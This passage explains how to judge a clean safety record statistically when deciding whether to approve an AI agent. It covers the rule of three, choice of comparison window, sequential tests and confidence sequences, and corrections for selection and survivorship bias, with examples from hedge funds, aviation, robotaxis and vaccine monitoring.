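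In this model, doing more tasks on the same day adds almost no evidence, since 300 tasks are already enough to recognise a bad day. Running a hundred times as many copies for nine days would supply the 270,000 tasks that the agent still needs, but it would only extend the record from 100 clean days to 109 and improve the bound from 1 in 670 to 1 in 730.

The penalty depends heavily on the 5%, which an organisation can't estimate from a record without incidents. It could instead check whether milder failures cluster by day, customer or software version. If they do, spreading the tasks over more days or customers would provide more evidence than adding copies.

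### Losses that haven't happened yet

A fund that each month has a 99% chance of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing 99% has an average return of zero, so nobody should pay a manager for it. But 55% of such funds (0.99^60) would gain every month for five years, and an investment in one of them would grow by 82% over that time.

Every return in a flawless record is 1%, so the measured standard deviation and the estimated standard error of the average are both zero, and the Sharpe ratio is infinite. A real fund's returns would vary a little, which would make the result more plausible, but it would still be wrong. If the good months varied around 1% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the monthly Sharpe ratio would be about 1, and the minimum track record length would be five months.

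Correcting for skewness doesn't solve this. The fund's true skewness is about −10 and its kurtosis is about 98, but an analyst has to estimate both from the record, which doesn't contain the month that makes them so extreme. The correction therefore works only for funds that have already had some of their bad months, and investors most need to avoid the funds that haven't had one yet.

The rule of three gives a better answer. After 60 months without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is 3/60, or 5% a month, which is well above the true rate of 1%. If disasters happened in 5% of months, the fund would lose an average of 4% a month, so the record is compatible with anything from a steady gain of 1% a month to rapid ruin. But to get this answer, the analyst has to think of the disaster first and know how much it would cost, because the rule only gives an upper bound on how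 often it happens.

Lo made up a more realistic example in 2001, a fund called Capital Decimation Partners. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, it would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999, gaining every year. The same money in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have grown to $367 million. The fund only sold put options on that index. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, so the seller, like an insurer, collects a premium every month and pays out in a crash. Running this fund takes no skill. Jorion (2018), in *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, uses it to show that past returns, and the high Sharpe ratio they produce, may not reveal a fund's risks.

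People have done this with real money. *Option Strategies* cites research in which selling a balanced pair of options on the index every week had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.19, more than double the stock market's. It also quotes a letter from the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer to his investors after very large losses: "We were successful for a long time. This time we did not succeed".

The software agent's record looks like that of a fund that sells insurance. If each task saves $2 and each serious incident costs $50,000, as before, the 30,000 clean tasks have saved $60,000. An agent that only breaks even, with one incident per 25,000 tasks, would still have a 30% chance of producing this record. At the upper bound of one incident per 10,000 tasks, the organisation would lose an average of $3 per task. A manager who looks only at the savings so far could not tell these agents from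 one that never fails.

Waiting for enough losses to measure their frequency isn't practical either. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, considers an event with a 5% chance of happening each year. Measuring that chance with a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or 475 years, during which the event would happen about 24 times. Similarly, measuring a rate of 1 serious incident per 100,000 tasks with a standard error of one fifth of that rate would take 2.5 million tasks, during which the agent would have about 25 serious incidents.

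Some analysts avoid the wait by assuming that returns follow a bell curve. They estimate its average and standard deviation from ordinary months and calculate how often a disaster should occur. Lo objects that hedge fund returns have many more extreme months than a bell curve predicts. The estimate looks precise because of the assumption, and ordinary months provide little evidence about whether that assumption holds for extreme ones.

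### Why incidents are harder than returns

A fund's monthly returns vary, and the Sharpe ratio relies on that variation to indicate how far the fund's measured average might be from its true average. A 36-month record can support a conclusion because all 36 returns contribute to it.

Organisations can't calculate a Sharpe ratio for safety, or a minimum track record length based on one, from a clean record. Serious incidents almost never happen, so the agent's record consists of 30,000 zeros. Its average and standard deviation are both zero, which leaves the ratio between them undefined.

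The bell curve is also much less suitable for incidents than for monthly returns. An agent at the tolerable rate causes an average of 0.3 incidents in 30,000 tasks, and a bell curve would assign a 29% probability to fewer than zero incidents. The approximation is often acceptable after a few years of monthly returns, but an agent would have to cause dozens of incidents before it was acceptable for incidents.

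Investors also have the advantage of being able to ask what a fund owns. Jorion notes that judging funds by their returns is easy and inexpensive, but useless for managers with short records and very slow to reveal a change of strategy. Anyone who saw a list of Capital Decimation Partners' holdings would have known at once that a crash could ruin it, whatever its past returns. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a list of its permissions. If the agent can delete the customer database, the organisation knows it could lose the database, even if the agent has completed 30,000 tasks without deleting it. But a put option specifies the conditions under which the seller must pay, whereas nobody can yet list the conditions under which an agent will misuse a permission.

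## Choosing the start and end of the comparison window

Every clean record covers a *comparison window*, the period between when someone starts and stops counting incidents. The organisation's 30,000 tasks might be everything the software agent has done, or they might be an incident-free stretch of a longer history that includes incidents. The rule of three gives the same bound of 1 in 10,000 in both cases. Someone who picks the dates after seeing the incidents can therefore make a dangerous agent look safe, even with correct arithmetic.

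### The cleanest stretch of a long record

Suppose a system has had ten incidents in ten years, scattered at random. There is a 30% chance that the decade contains an incident-free stretch of more than three years. Anyone who reports only that stretch and applies the rule of three will get an upper bound below one incident a year, although the true rate is one a year. The upper bound should fall below the true rate only 5% of the time.

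Ten incidents divide the decade into 11 gaps, including the ones at either end. Each gap has a 0.7^10, or 2.8%, chance of being longer than three years. Multiplying that by 11 gives 31%, but counts the cases with two such gaps twice. Subtracting the duplicates gives the 30%. Using the whole decade would give a bound of 1.7 incidents a year, which is above the true rate.

The longer the history, the more stretches there are to choose from. The table shows this for an agent that causes one incident per 10,000 tasks on average. A run of 30,000 clean tasks is supposed to rule out any higher rate. The chances are slightly higher than in the example with exactly ten incidents, because here the number of incidents can vary.

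| Tasks in the whole record | Chance that it contains 30,000 clean tasks in a row |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 200,000 | 65% |
| 300,000 | 81% |

A reader who knows the length of the whole record can correct for this. If the 30,000 tasks are the cleanest stretch in a record of 100,000, the multiplier in the rule of three rises from 3 to about 5.6, and the upper bound on the incident rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,300.

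The rule of three still works when an incident sets one end of the window, as long as the other end was fixed beforehand. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* describes a simulation of a factory that tests every product from the start of production and stops just before the first defect. Over 10,000 runs at each of three defect rates, the 3/*n* bound was correct about 95% of the time. An incident can also set the start of the window. If a company reports on 31 December how long its agent has gone since the last incident, and would have reported any result, the rule works. It stops working if the company waits to report until the result is impressive.

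### Restarting the count after each incident

Littlewood and a colleague came across such a case at a nuclear power station. A utility company had offered to show its regulator that the software for shutting down a reactor failed at most once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence took 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed, engineers would have to fix the fault, and some people proposed that the repaired software then take the same test as if it were new. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) points out that software nobody had repaired would also pass eventually if it could keep retaking the test.

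We can calculate how long that takes for the software agent. Suppose its true incident rate, λ, is exactly the tolerable one of 1 in 100,000 tasks, and the organisation will approve it after the first 300,000 clean tasks in a row. Each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−3), or 5%, so the agent needs e^3, or about 20, attempts on average. All but the last end in an incident, which makes 19 incidents. These come once per 1/λ tasks, so the average exposure before approval is

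(e^3 − 1) / λ

or about 1.9 million tasks. At 300 tasks a day, that would take 17 years, but 30 copies of the agent would do it in seven months. An agent twice as dangerous as allowed would need about 20 million tasks and would cause about 400 serious incidents on the way, and it too would end up with a clean record of 300,000 tasks.

### Checking until the result is significant

Comparisons with a benchmark have a similar weakness. A robotaxi company might test every quarter whether its cars crash less often than human drivers, and announce the first significant result. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of getting at least one rises with every test.

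Medical researchers worked out the size of this effect in the 1970s because they kept checking on clinical trials that were still running. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of finding at least one significant difference between two equally good treatments, using two-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Number of tests on the growing data | Chance of a false positive |
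|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, give less than a 25% chance overall because they share most of their data and so tend to agree. With unlimited tests, a false positive is certain. Bayesian methods can have the same problem. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) found that stopping as soon as the calculated probability of a benefit passes a threshold such as 97.5% can produce far too many false positives.

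Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, the investigators looked at the results while the trial was running, usually every four to six months, but most had no rule for when to stop. He proposed fixing the number of looks in advance and using the same stricter significance threshold at each one. With five looks, a threshold of *p* < 0.0158 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. He illustrated this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, 53% of patients had responded to one combination and 34% to the other. The *p*-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so the difference was interesting but inconclusive.

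### A benchmark that moves

The human benchmark also depends on the period chosen. Kalra and Paddock call human driving "a moving target", because the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The rate has since risen and fallen again, as shown in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. NHTSA's figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections. The last column applies the rule of three to each rate.

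| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death needed to beat that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1.73 | 173 million |
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2021 | 1.38 | 217 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| January to March 2026 | 0.99 | 303 million |

A fleet with no deaths in 250 million miles would be significantly safer than the drivers of 2021, but not than those of 2025. Its owner could choose 2021 as the comparison year to get the more favorable result.

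The rate also depends on the season and the source. In 2014, it was 18% higher in the last quarter than in the first, so the 0.99 for early 2026 partly reflects the time of year. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, estimates 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

The fairest benchmark covers the same dates as the system's record and weights each period by the share of the system's miles driven in it. Suppose the human rate was 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025, and a fleet drove 10 million miles in the first year and 90 million in the second. The human rate to compare it with is 0.1 × 1.38 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 1.13. A simple average of the two years would be 1.24, which would make the fleet look better than it should.

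A benchmark can also drift because people get better at recording incidents. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a test of a US monitoring system on an older and a newer whooping cough vaccine. The older vaccine was known to cause more seizures in children, but the test made it look safer because the number of recorded seizures had been rising over time, probably as data collection improved. An organisation that improves its monitoring while it replaces an old agent can expect the same distortion.

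### Concorde's only crash

CBS News' *Concorde Has Good Safety Record* reported in July 2000 that Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had been considered one of the safest planes in the world, with no fatal accidents in more than 30 years of flight. On 25 July, one caught fire after take-off near Paris and crashed into a hotel, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The crash raised Concorde's rate from zero to 12.5 fatal events per million flights, the highest of any model listed in The AirSafe Journal's *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000).

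The thirty-year record covered fewer than 80,000 flights by at most 14 of these planes. Boeing's 737 fleet made more flights than that every ten days. The 737 had crashed 77 times by then, according to a newspaper article by Don Phillips that SeoulMan (2000) reposted in *Aircraft Safety Statistics*. Over roughly 80 million flights, that is about one crash per million.

The day before the crash, the upper bound on Concorde's rate was 3/80,000, or about 37 crashes per million flights. The clean record therefore never showed that Concorde was as safe as a 737, or nearly as safe. The day after, the bound was 59 per million. The crash moved Concorde's estimated rate from best to worst but changed the range of plausible rates much less. With one crash, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 70 per million, which still includes the 737's rate. A plane exactly as safe as the 737 would have had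 an 8% chance of crashing at least once in 80,000 flights.

The days just before and just after a first crash are both bad times to calculate a crash rate. The estimate is always zero before the crash, which is too low, and immediately afterward it is too high 63% of the time, because the counting stops at the crash. The 737 has a much longer record, so one more crash would have raised its rate by only about 1%.

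### Fixing the dates and reporting every window

The simplest remedy is to write down the start and end of the window before any incidents are known. The start should be an event that incidents can't influence, such as the first day of deployment or the release of a new version. The end should be an amount of exposure, such as 300,000 tasks, because the amount of evidence collected by a calendar date is unpredictable. If anyone plans to check the results earlier, the plan should give the number and timing of the checks. The statistician Klim McPherson recommended this for clinical trials in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

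An organisation can't choose the dates in advance for a record that already exists, but it can report every reasonable window: since launch, since the last update, and for each year. Including earlier incidents can even strengthen the evidence that the agent is safe, because the longer window also includes more clean tasks. Suppose the agent has done 100,000 tasks, with incidents at tasks 35,000 and 70,000. The last 30,000 tasks are clean and give a bound of 1 in 10,000. The whole record has a multiplier of 6.30 because it contains two incidents, but it is so much longer that its bound is 1 in 16,000.

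### Tests that can stop at any time

Few organisations will run an agent for three years without checking the results, nor should they, because an agent that keeps causing incidents has to be stopped. *Sequential tests* allow for checking along the way by setting a threshold high enough to cover every possible stopping time. Abraham Wald published the first widely used sequential test in 1945.

Wald's test compares two possible incident rates. For the software agent, let these be the tolerable rate, 1 in 100,000, and a rate ten times lower. The organisation keeps track of the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the record is under the lower rate than under the tolerable one. After *n* tasks with *k* incidents, Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a formula that works out as

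0.1^*k* × e^(0.9*n*/100,000)

The ratio starts at 1. Every 100,000 clean tasks multiply it by about 2.5, and every incident divides it by 10. The organisation approves the agent if the ratio ever reaches 20.

The number 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If the agent's true rate is exactly at the tolerable limit, the likelihood ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a higher chance would make the expected winnings worth more than the original dollar, and the games wouldn't be fair. So at most 5% of agents at the limit will ever pass, however often the organisation looks and whenever it stops. Agents above the limit are even less likely to pass.

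After 30,000 clean tasks, the agent's ratio is 1.3, far below the 20 it needs to pass. It would reach 20 after 333,000 clean tasks, 11% more than the 300,000 that the rule of three requires. However, an incident no longer ends the test. Each one raises the number of clean tasks needed by 256,000. An agent that is ten times safer than required will always pass eventually, after 447,000 tasks on average, whereas 26% of such agents fail the ordinary zero-incident test.

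An agent that is only twice as safe as required has about an even chance of ever passing this version of the test. If the organisation instead sets the second rate at half the tolerable one, such an agent will always pass eventually, but it needs 599,000 tasks if it has no incidents and nearly two million on average. Setting the second rate at zero gives the rule of three, under which 300,000 tasks without an incident are enough, but a single incident reduces the ratio to zero permanently.

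Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which the organisation rejects the agent. If that threshold is a ratio of 1/20, two incidents in the first 179,000 tasks would end the test. An agent ten times safer than required has at most a 5% chance of being rejected this way.

### Bounds that stay valid

A sequential test gives only a pass or a fail, while a *confidence sequence* gives an upper bound that the organisation can update after every task. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains how this differs from an ordinary confidence interval. The interval's 95% confidence level applies at a single sample size chosen in advance, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at all sample sizes at once.

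Lindon and Kallus, who work at Netflix, developed theirs for problems such as crash reports after a software update, where the company wants to withdraw a bad update as soon as possible. Their method averages the likelihood ratio over many possible second rates, so nobody has to pick one. With their setting φ = 1 and no incidents, a rate stays in the sequence as long as

e^*m* / (1 + *m*) ≤ 20

where *m* is the average number of incidents that this rate would have caused so far. The largest such *m* is 4.74. By coincidence, this is the same equation that gives the ordinary bound after one incident, so a clean record costs as much under this method as a record with one incident does under the usual one. The agent's bound after 30,000 clean tasks is 1 in 6,300 instead of 1 in 10,000.

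The table compares the total number of tasks the agent needs to support the tolerable rate under each method.

| Incidents | One look at a length fixed in advance | Wald's test (second rate ten times lower) | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 333,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 589,000 | 720,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 845,000 | 930,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 1.10 million | 1.12 million |

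The first column requires the least operation, but the organisation has to choose one row and keep to it. In the other two columns, it can start at the top and move down a row whenever an incident happens. Wald's test is probably best for an organisation that mainly wants a decision and has a fair idea of how safe the agent is. The confidence sequence is better for a figure that a company publishes every month. It also doesn't require the incident rate to stay constant, because it bounds the average rate so far.

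Neither method protects against incidents that come in clusters, and even a guarantee that looks very general can fail when its assumptions don't hold. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through alarms of this type, and they went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends checking how often an alarm goes off on data known to be clean before relying on it.

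### Watching for too many incidents

Vaccine regulators use sequential tests in the opposite direction, starting from the assumption that a vaccine causes no extra illness and looking for an early warning if it does. They usually use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, it uses whichever higher rate best fits the data, instead of a second rate chosen beforehand as in Wald's test. This makes the likelihood ratio larger, so the threshold must be stricter. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that researchers calculate the threshold before surveillance starts, from the number of looks and the amount of data they expect at each. The American system was designed for weekly looks, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly ones.

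An organisation could run such an alarm alongside the test for approval. Using Wald's simpler version, with a second rate ten times *higher* than the tolerable one, the alarm would sound if the software agent had two incidents in its first 17,900 tasks or three in its first 43,500. An agent at the tolerable rate would have at most a 5% chance of ever setting it off. But a silent alarm doesn't show that the agent is safe, because an agent with a few times the tolerable rate could run for a long time without setting it off.

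Late reports also affect the two kinds of test differently. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that vaccine researchers can count events they missed earlier at the next look without causing extra false alarms. But an approval test passes agents with few incidents, so an incident reported late may mean that the agent should not have passed.

### Starting again after a real repair

There is a good argument for restarting the count when engineers have found and removed the cause of an incident. The repaired agent is a different system, and it seems unfair to judge it by a fault it no longer has. If the agent deleted a database and the organisation then took away its permission to delete databases, that incident can't happen again. Restarting also looks cautious, because the count leaves out the tasks the agent completed without incident before the failure.

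Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the count of incident-free operation after a repair isn't always cautious. An early failure suggests that the developers are not very good or that the problem is harder than they thought, even after they fix the fault. The fault may also have contributed very little to the failure rate, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Wright therefore assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged, and count the failures and operation from both before and after it.

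They consider two rules. The first sets a total number of tasks for each number of failures, like the first column of the table above. The second, which they prefer, requires a given chance of completing a given amount of future work without an incident. If they start with no particular opinion about the agent, 300,000 clean tasks give it a 99% chance of completing the next 3,000 without an incident. After one incident, the agent needs 601,000 tasks in total to get back to 99%.

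| Rule | Clean tasks still needed after an incident at task 50,000 | After an incident at task 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from zero | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Fixed total | 424,000 | 224,000 |
| Littlewood and Wright's preferred rule | 551,000 | 351,000 |

Restarting is more lenient than the fixed total if the incident happens in the first 174,000 tasks, and stricter if it happens later. Under the preferred rule, the second test is always longer than the first, so an incident never makes the remaining test easier. But a repair doesn't shorten the test under this rule, even with excellent evidence that it worked, which seems too strict for the agent that lost its permission to delete databases.

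A compromise is to allow restarts but make each new test longer. The organisation can divide its 5% false positive rate among the attempts, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each one after that. The first test then takes 369,000 clean tasks, 23% more than a single test at the full 5% would take. Each later test is about 69,000 tasks longer than the one before, so the second takes 438,000 and the third 508,000. However many restarts there are, an agent at the tolerable rate has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if none of the repairs had any effect.

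## Correcting for selection among systems and reports

A clean record often reaches a decision-maker because somebody picked it. A vendor may have built several agents and shown only the one with the cleanest log. Other agents may have been withdrawn from the market after an incident, leaving their records unavailable. The rule of three assumes that the decision-maker would have seen the agent's record however it turned out, so its upper bound on the incident rate is too low if the vendor showed the record because it was clean.

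### The best of twenty agents

Suppose a vendor tests 20 equally dangerous agents for long enough that each causes one incident on average. Each agent has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of causing none, so about seven will finish with clean records by luck.

The problem remains in longer trials. An agent with a true incident rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without an incident. But a vendor with 20 such agents has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one clean record to show.

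A corrected bound has to be so high that a clean record would be surprising even from the luckiest of *N* agents. One agent with rate *r* has a clean record after *n* tasks with probability e^(−*rn*), and the chance that at least one of *N* agents does is at most *N* times that. Setting *N* × e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives

*r* = ln(*N*/0.05) / *n*

For 20 agents, ln(400) is 6.0, so the bound is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Statisticians call this adjustment a *Bonferroni correction*, and it works even if the agents' incidents are not independent.

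| Agents the vendor chose from | Multiplier | Upper bound after 30,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1 in 6,500 | 461,000 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 1 in 5,000 | 599,000 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 1 in 3,900 | 760,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 3,000 | 990,000 |

The multiplier grows slowly with *N*, so a rough value of *N* is enough. If the organisation assumes 20 agents and there were 40, it uses a multiplier of 6.0 instead of 6.7. *N* should include every agent that the vendor would have shown if its record had been clean, even abandoned prototypes. The correction also applies when an organisation collects records from 20 vendors and picks an agent with a clean one, but not when it had already chosen the agent for another reason, such as price.

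Testing one system in many ways has the same effect. If a company's robotaxis are exactly as safe as human drivers, and it compares them on 20 unrelated types of crash, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one type on which they look significantly safer.

The simplest remedy is to give the chosen agent a new trial, because luck in the first trial doesn't carry over to the second. The ordinary rule of three then applies to the new tasks alone. With 20 candidates, this gives a smaller upper bound on the incident rate than applying the corrected formula to both trials together, if the second trial is longer than the first. The organisation should decide which calculation to use before the second trial starts.

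### The luckiest of many funds

Financial researchers have this problem on a larger scale, because a computer can try thousands of trading strategies on old prices. If none of *N* strategies has any skill, their measured Sharpe ratios scatter around zero with some standard error σ. The highest of them is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln *N*). A closer approximation is

*SR*_0 = σ × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × z(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

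where γ is about 0.577 and z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it.

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a statistic of the same name, which uses *SR*_0 instead of zero as the benchmark. The statistic subtracts *SR*_0 from the fund's measured ratio, divides the difference by the standard error, and converts the result to a percentage using the bell curve.

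Suppose the fund with an annual ratio of 1 after three years was the best of 20. For a fund with no skill, the standard error of the annual ratio over three years is 1/√3, or 0.58. For *N* = 20, the expression in square brackets is 1.90, so *SR*_0 is 1.1. On average, the best of 20 funds without skill would therefore have a slightly higher ratio than this fund. The fund scores 95% against a benchmark of zero, which looks significant, but only 43% against *SR*_0.

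The correction can be too strict. A fund with an annual ratio of 2 would score 92%, just short of the usual 95% threshold, although the best of 20 funds without skill would do that well only about 1% of the time. This happens because the formula subtracts the ratio the best fund would be expected to reach by luck alone, and then also allows for the full uncertainty of a single fund. The fund would pass under the Bonferroni correction.

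A course chapter called *Backtesting and Validation* applies the method to 200 simulated strategies with no skill, using 20 years of monthly returns. The best strategy had an annual ratio of about 0.5 and scored 98.8% against a benchmark of zero, but only 49.3% after the correction. Real searches can be larger. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a list of everything tried, which had 545 entries when the main trading strategies were evaluated on 139 days of data. The benchmark for one strategy was 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, far above what any of the paper's strategies achieved.

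Subtracting the winner's expected luck makes the most sense when all the strategies are equally good, but then one could simply average their results. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) compared several corrections in simulations with 10 to 1,000 strategies. The James-Stein estimator, which moves the winner's Sharpe ratio towards the average of all the strategies, did best in many realistic settings, but it did worse than subtraction when the strategies came in two distinct groups, good and bad.

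The same idea works for the 20 agents if the vendor reveals all their records. Suppose each agent ran 30,000 tasks and they averaged one incident each. If they all had the same true rate, chance alone would give the counts a variance of about one. If the observed variance is one, the agents probably don't differ, and the best estimate for an agent with no incidents is the average rate, 1 in 30,000. If the variance is two, about half of it reflects real differences. The estimate for an agent with no incidents then moves halfway from the average to its own result of zero, which gives 0.5 incidents in 30,000 tasks, or 1 in 60,000. Twenty agents are too few to measure a variance precisely, so this is only a rough guide.

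### How many of the agents that pass are safe

As with hedge funds, the chance that an agent that passes the test is unsafe depends on how many of the tested agents are unsafe. A *p*-value of 5% doesn't mean that this chance is 5%.

The *false discovery rate* is the share of passing agents that should have failed. Suppose 200 agents take the test that requires 300,000 tasks without an incident. The safe ones are ten times safer than required, so 74% of them pass. The unsafe ones are exactly at the limit, and 5% of them pass.

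| Share of the 200 agents that are safe | Safe agents that pass | Unsafe agents that pass | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74 | 5 | 6% |
| 10% | 15 | 9 | 38% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 10 | 87% |

The false discovery rate also depends on how dangerous the unsafe agents are. If they were twice as dangerous as allowed, only 0.25% of them would pass, and the rate in the middle row would fall to 3%.

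The Bonferroni correction controls the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false positive. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) argues that investors should control this rate because they usually pick the single best strategy. The same reasoning applies to an organisation that wants one agent. A regulator that approves dozens of agents may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which usually takes less testing.

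Benjamini and Hochberg published a standard correction for this kind of selection in 1995. If *k* of *N* independent agents have clean records of the same length, all *k* can pass once each agent's *p*-value is at most 5% × *k*/*N*, so each agent needs a shorter record when more of the others are clean too. With 20 agents and a tolerable rate of 1 incident in 100,000 tasks, a single clean agent needs 599,000 tasks, the same as under the Bonferroni correction. If ten are clean, they need 369,000 each, and if all 20 are, they need 300,000 each.

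If many teams are searching, it's possible that nobody knows how many tests they have run in total. *Backtesting and Validation* reports that Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted 316 published "factors", characteristics that supposedly predict share returns. Most had results about two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Harvey and his colleagues argued that the threshold should be about three because researchers had tested so many factors.

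### Funds and agents that disappeared

*Survivorship bias* arises when a comparison includes only the systems that still exist. Investment funds are well suited to measuring it because researchers have tracked down the returns of many funds that closed. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) studied 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995. The 725 that had disappeared by the end had earned about 4 percentage points a year less than the survivors.

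Leaving out closed funds raised the measured average annual return by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Over 15 years, an extra point a year adds up to about 16%. The bias grows because investment companies tend to close a fund after several bad years, so many funds that did badly last year are still open, but most that did badly ten years ago have closed.

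AI agents would probably disappear faster, since one serious incident can be enough. Suppose a market starts with 100 agents. Half have a true incident rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks, and half have a rate of 1 in 10,000. Each does up to 30,000 tasks, and its vendor withdraws it after its first incident. About 40 agents will remain, having completed 1.2 million tasks in total without an incident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 400,000 on their average rate, but their true average is about 1 in 64,000.

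The 60 withdrawn agents caused one incident each. If we include them, there were 60 incidents in about 1.8 million tasks, or 1 in 29,000. The remaining agents are safer than that, because most of the dangerous ones have been withdrawn, but they aren't nearly as safe as their combined record suggests.

To avoid this bias, researchers can list every system at the start and follow all of them to the end. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) followed all the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged with another, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received. For AI agents, a regulator could keep a register of every deployed version, including those that vendors later withdrew.

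The records of withdrawn systems are biased in the other direction. About 13 of the 60 withdrawn agents had the lower incident rate and were unlucky. Linnainmaa found the same effect in funds, some of which close after bad luck and so look worse than they were. He estimated this *reverse survivorship bias* at 0.43 to 0.62 percentage points a year (summarised in CFA Institute, 2013).

### Companies that choose what to publish

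IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that American rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars drive or whether a human driver was on board for those miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Of the 159 crashes that IIHS researchers thought a person would have reported, 89 involved Waymo's cars, 50 Cruise's and 10 Zoox's, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026).

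Ten crashes could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on the miles driven. Zoox's crash rate would be about two and a half times the human rate in that study if its cars had driven one million miles, and about a quarter of the human rate if they had driven ten million. Cruise is also an example of survivorship, since its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Judging robotaxis by Waymo's figures leaves out a company with more than half as many of these crashes as Waymo and an unknown crash rate.

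A company can also publish its mileage without the details of its crashes. Tesla asked regulators to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential business information until May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving. A safety monitor was in the car both times, so these crashes probably didn't happen during Tesla's "unsupervised" miles. Outsiders need such details to match crashes to miles.

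Hedge funds can choose whether to report their returns to commercial databases. In *Out of the Dark*, Aiken, Clifford and Ellis (2013) collected returns that funds had never reported to these databases and found that the funds that did report performed significantly better. Robotaxi companies may have reasons other than a bad record for keeping their mileage private, so withholding it is only weak evidence of a bad record.

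Voluntary reporting doesn't always distort the conclusion about a single company. If the organisation had already decided to look at a company that would publish its record only if it were clean, the rule of three still gives a valid bound, because a company with a high incident rate would probably have had an incident and published nothing. The bound is misleading if the organisation looks at whichever company has published a clean record. In that case it needs the correction for the best of *N*, where *N* is the number of companies that could have published a clean record.

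Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is far too large to come from picking the luckiest of a few companies, but its record doesn't show how safe the other companies are.

### Incidents that would leave nobody to count them

The most extreme selection effect concerns catastrophes that would have killed everyone who could have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that such events make the past look safer than it was.

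The simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability was one in two, so the survivors' history understates it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and they conclude that we can learn nothing from history about the frequency of events that nobody could survive.

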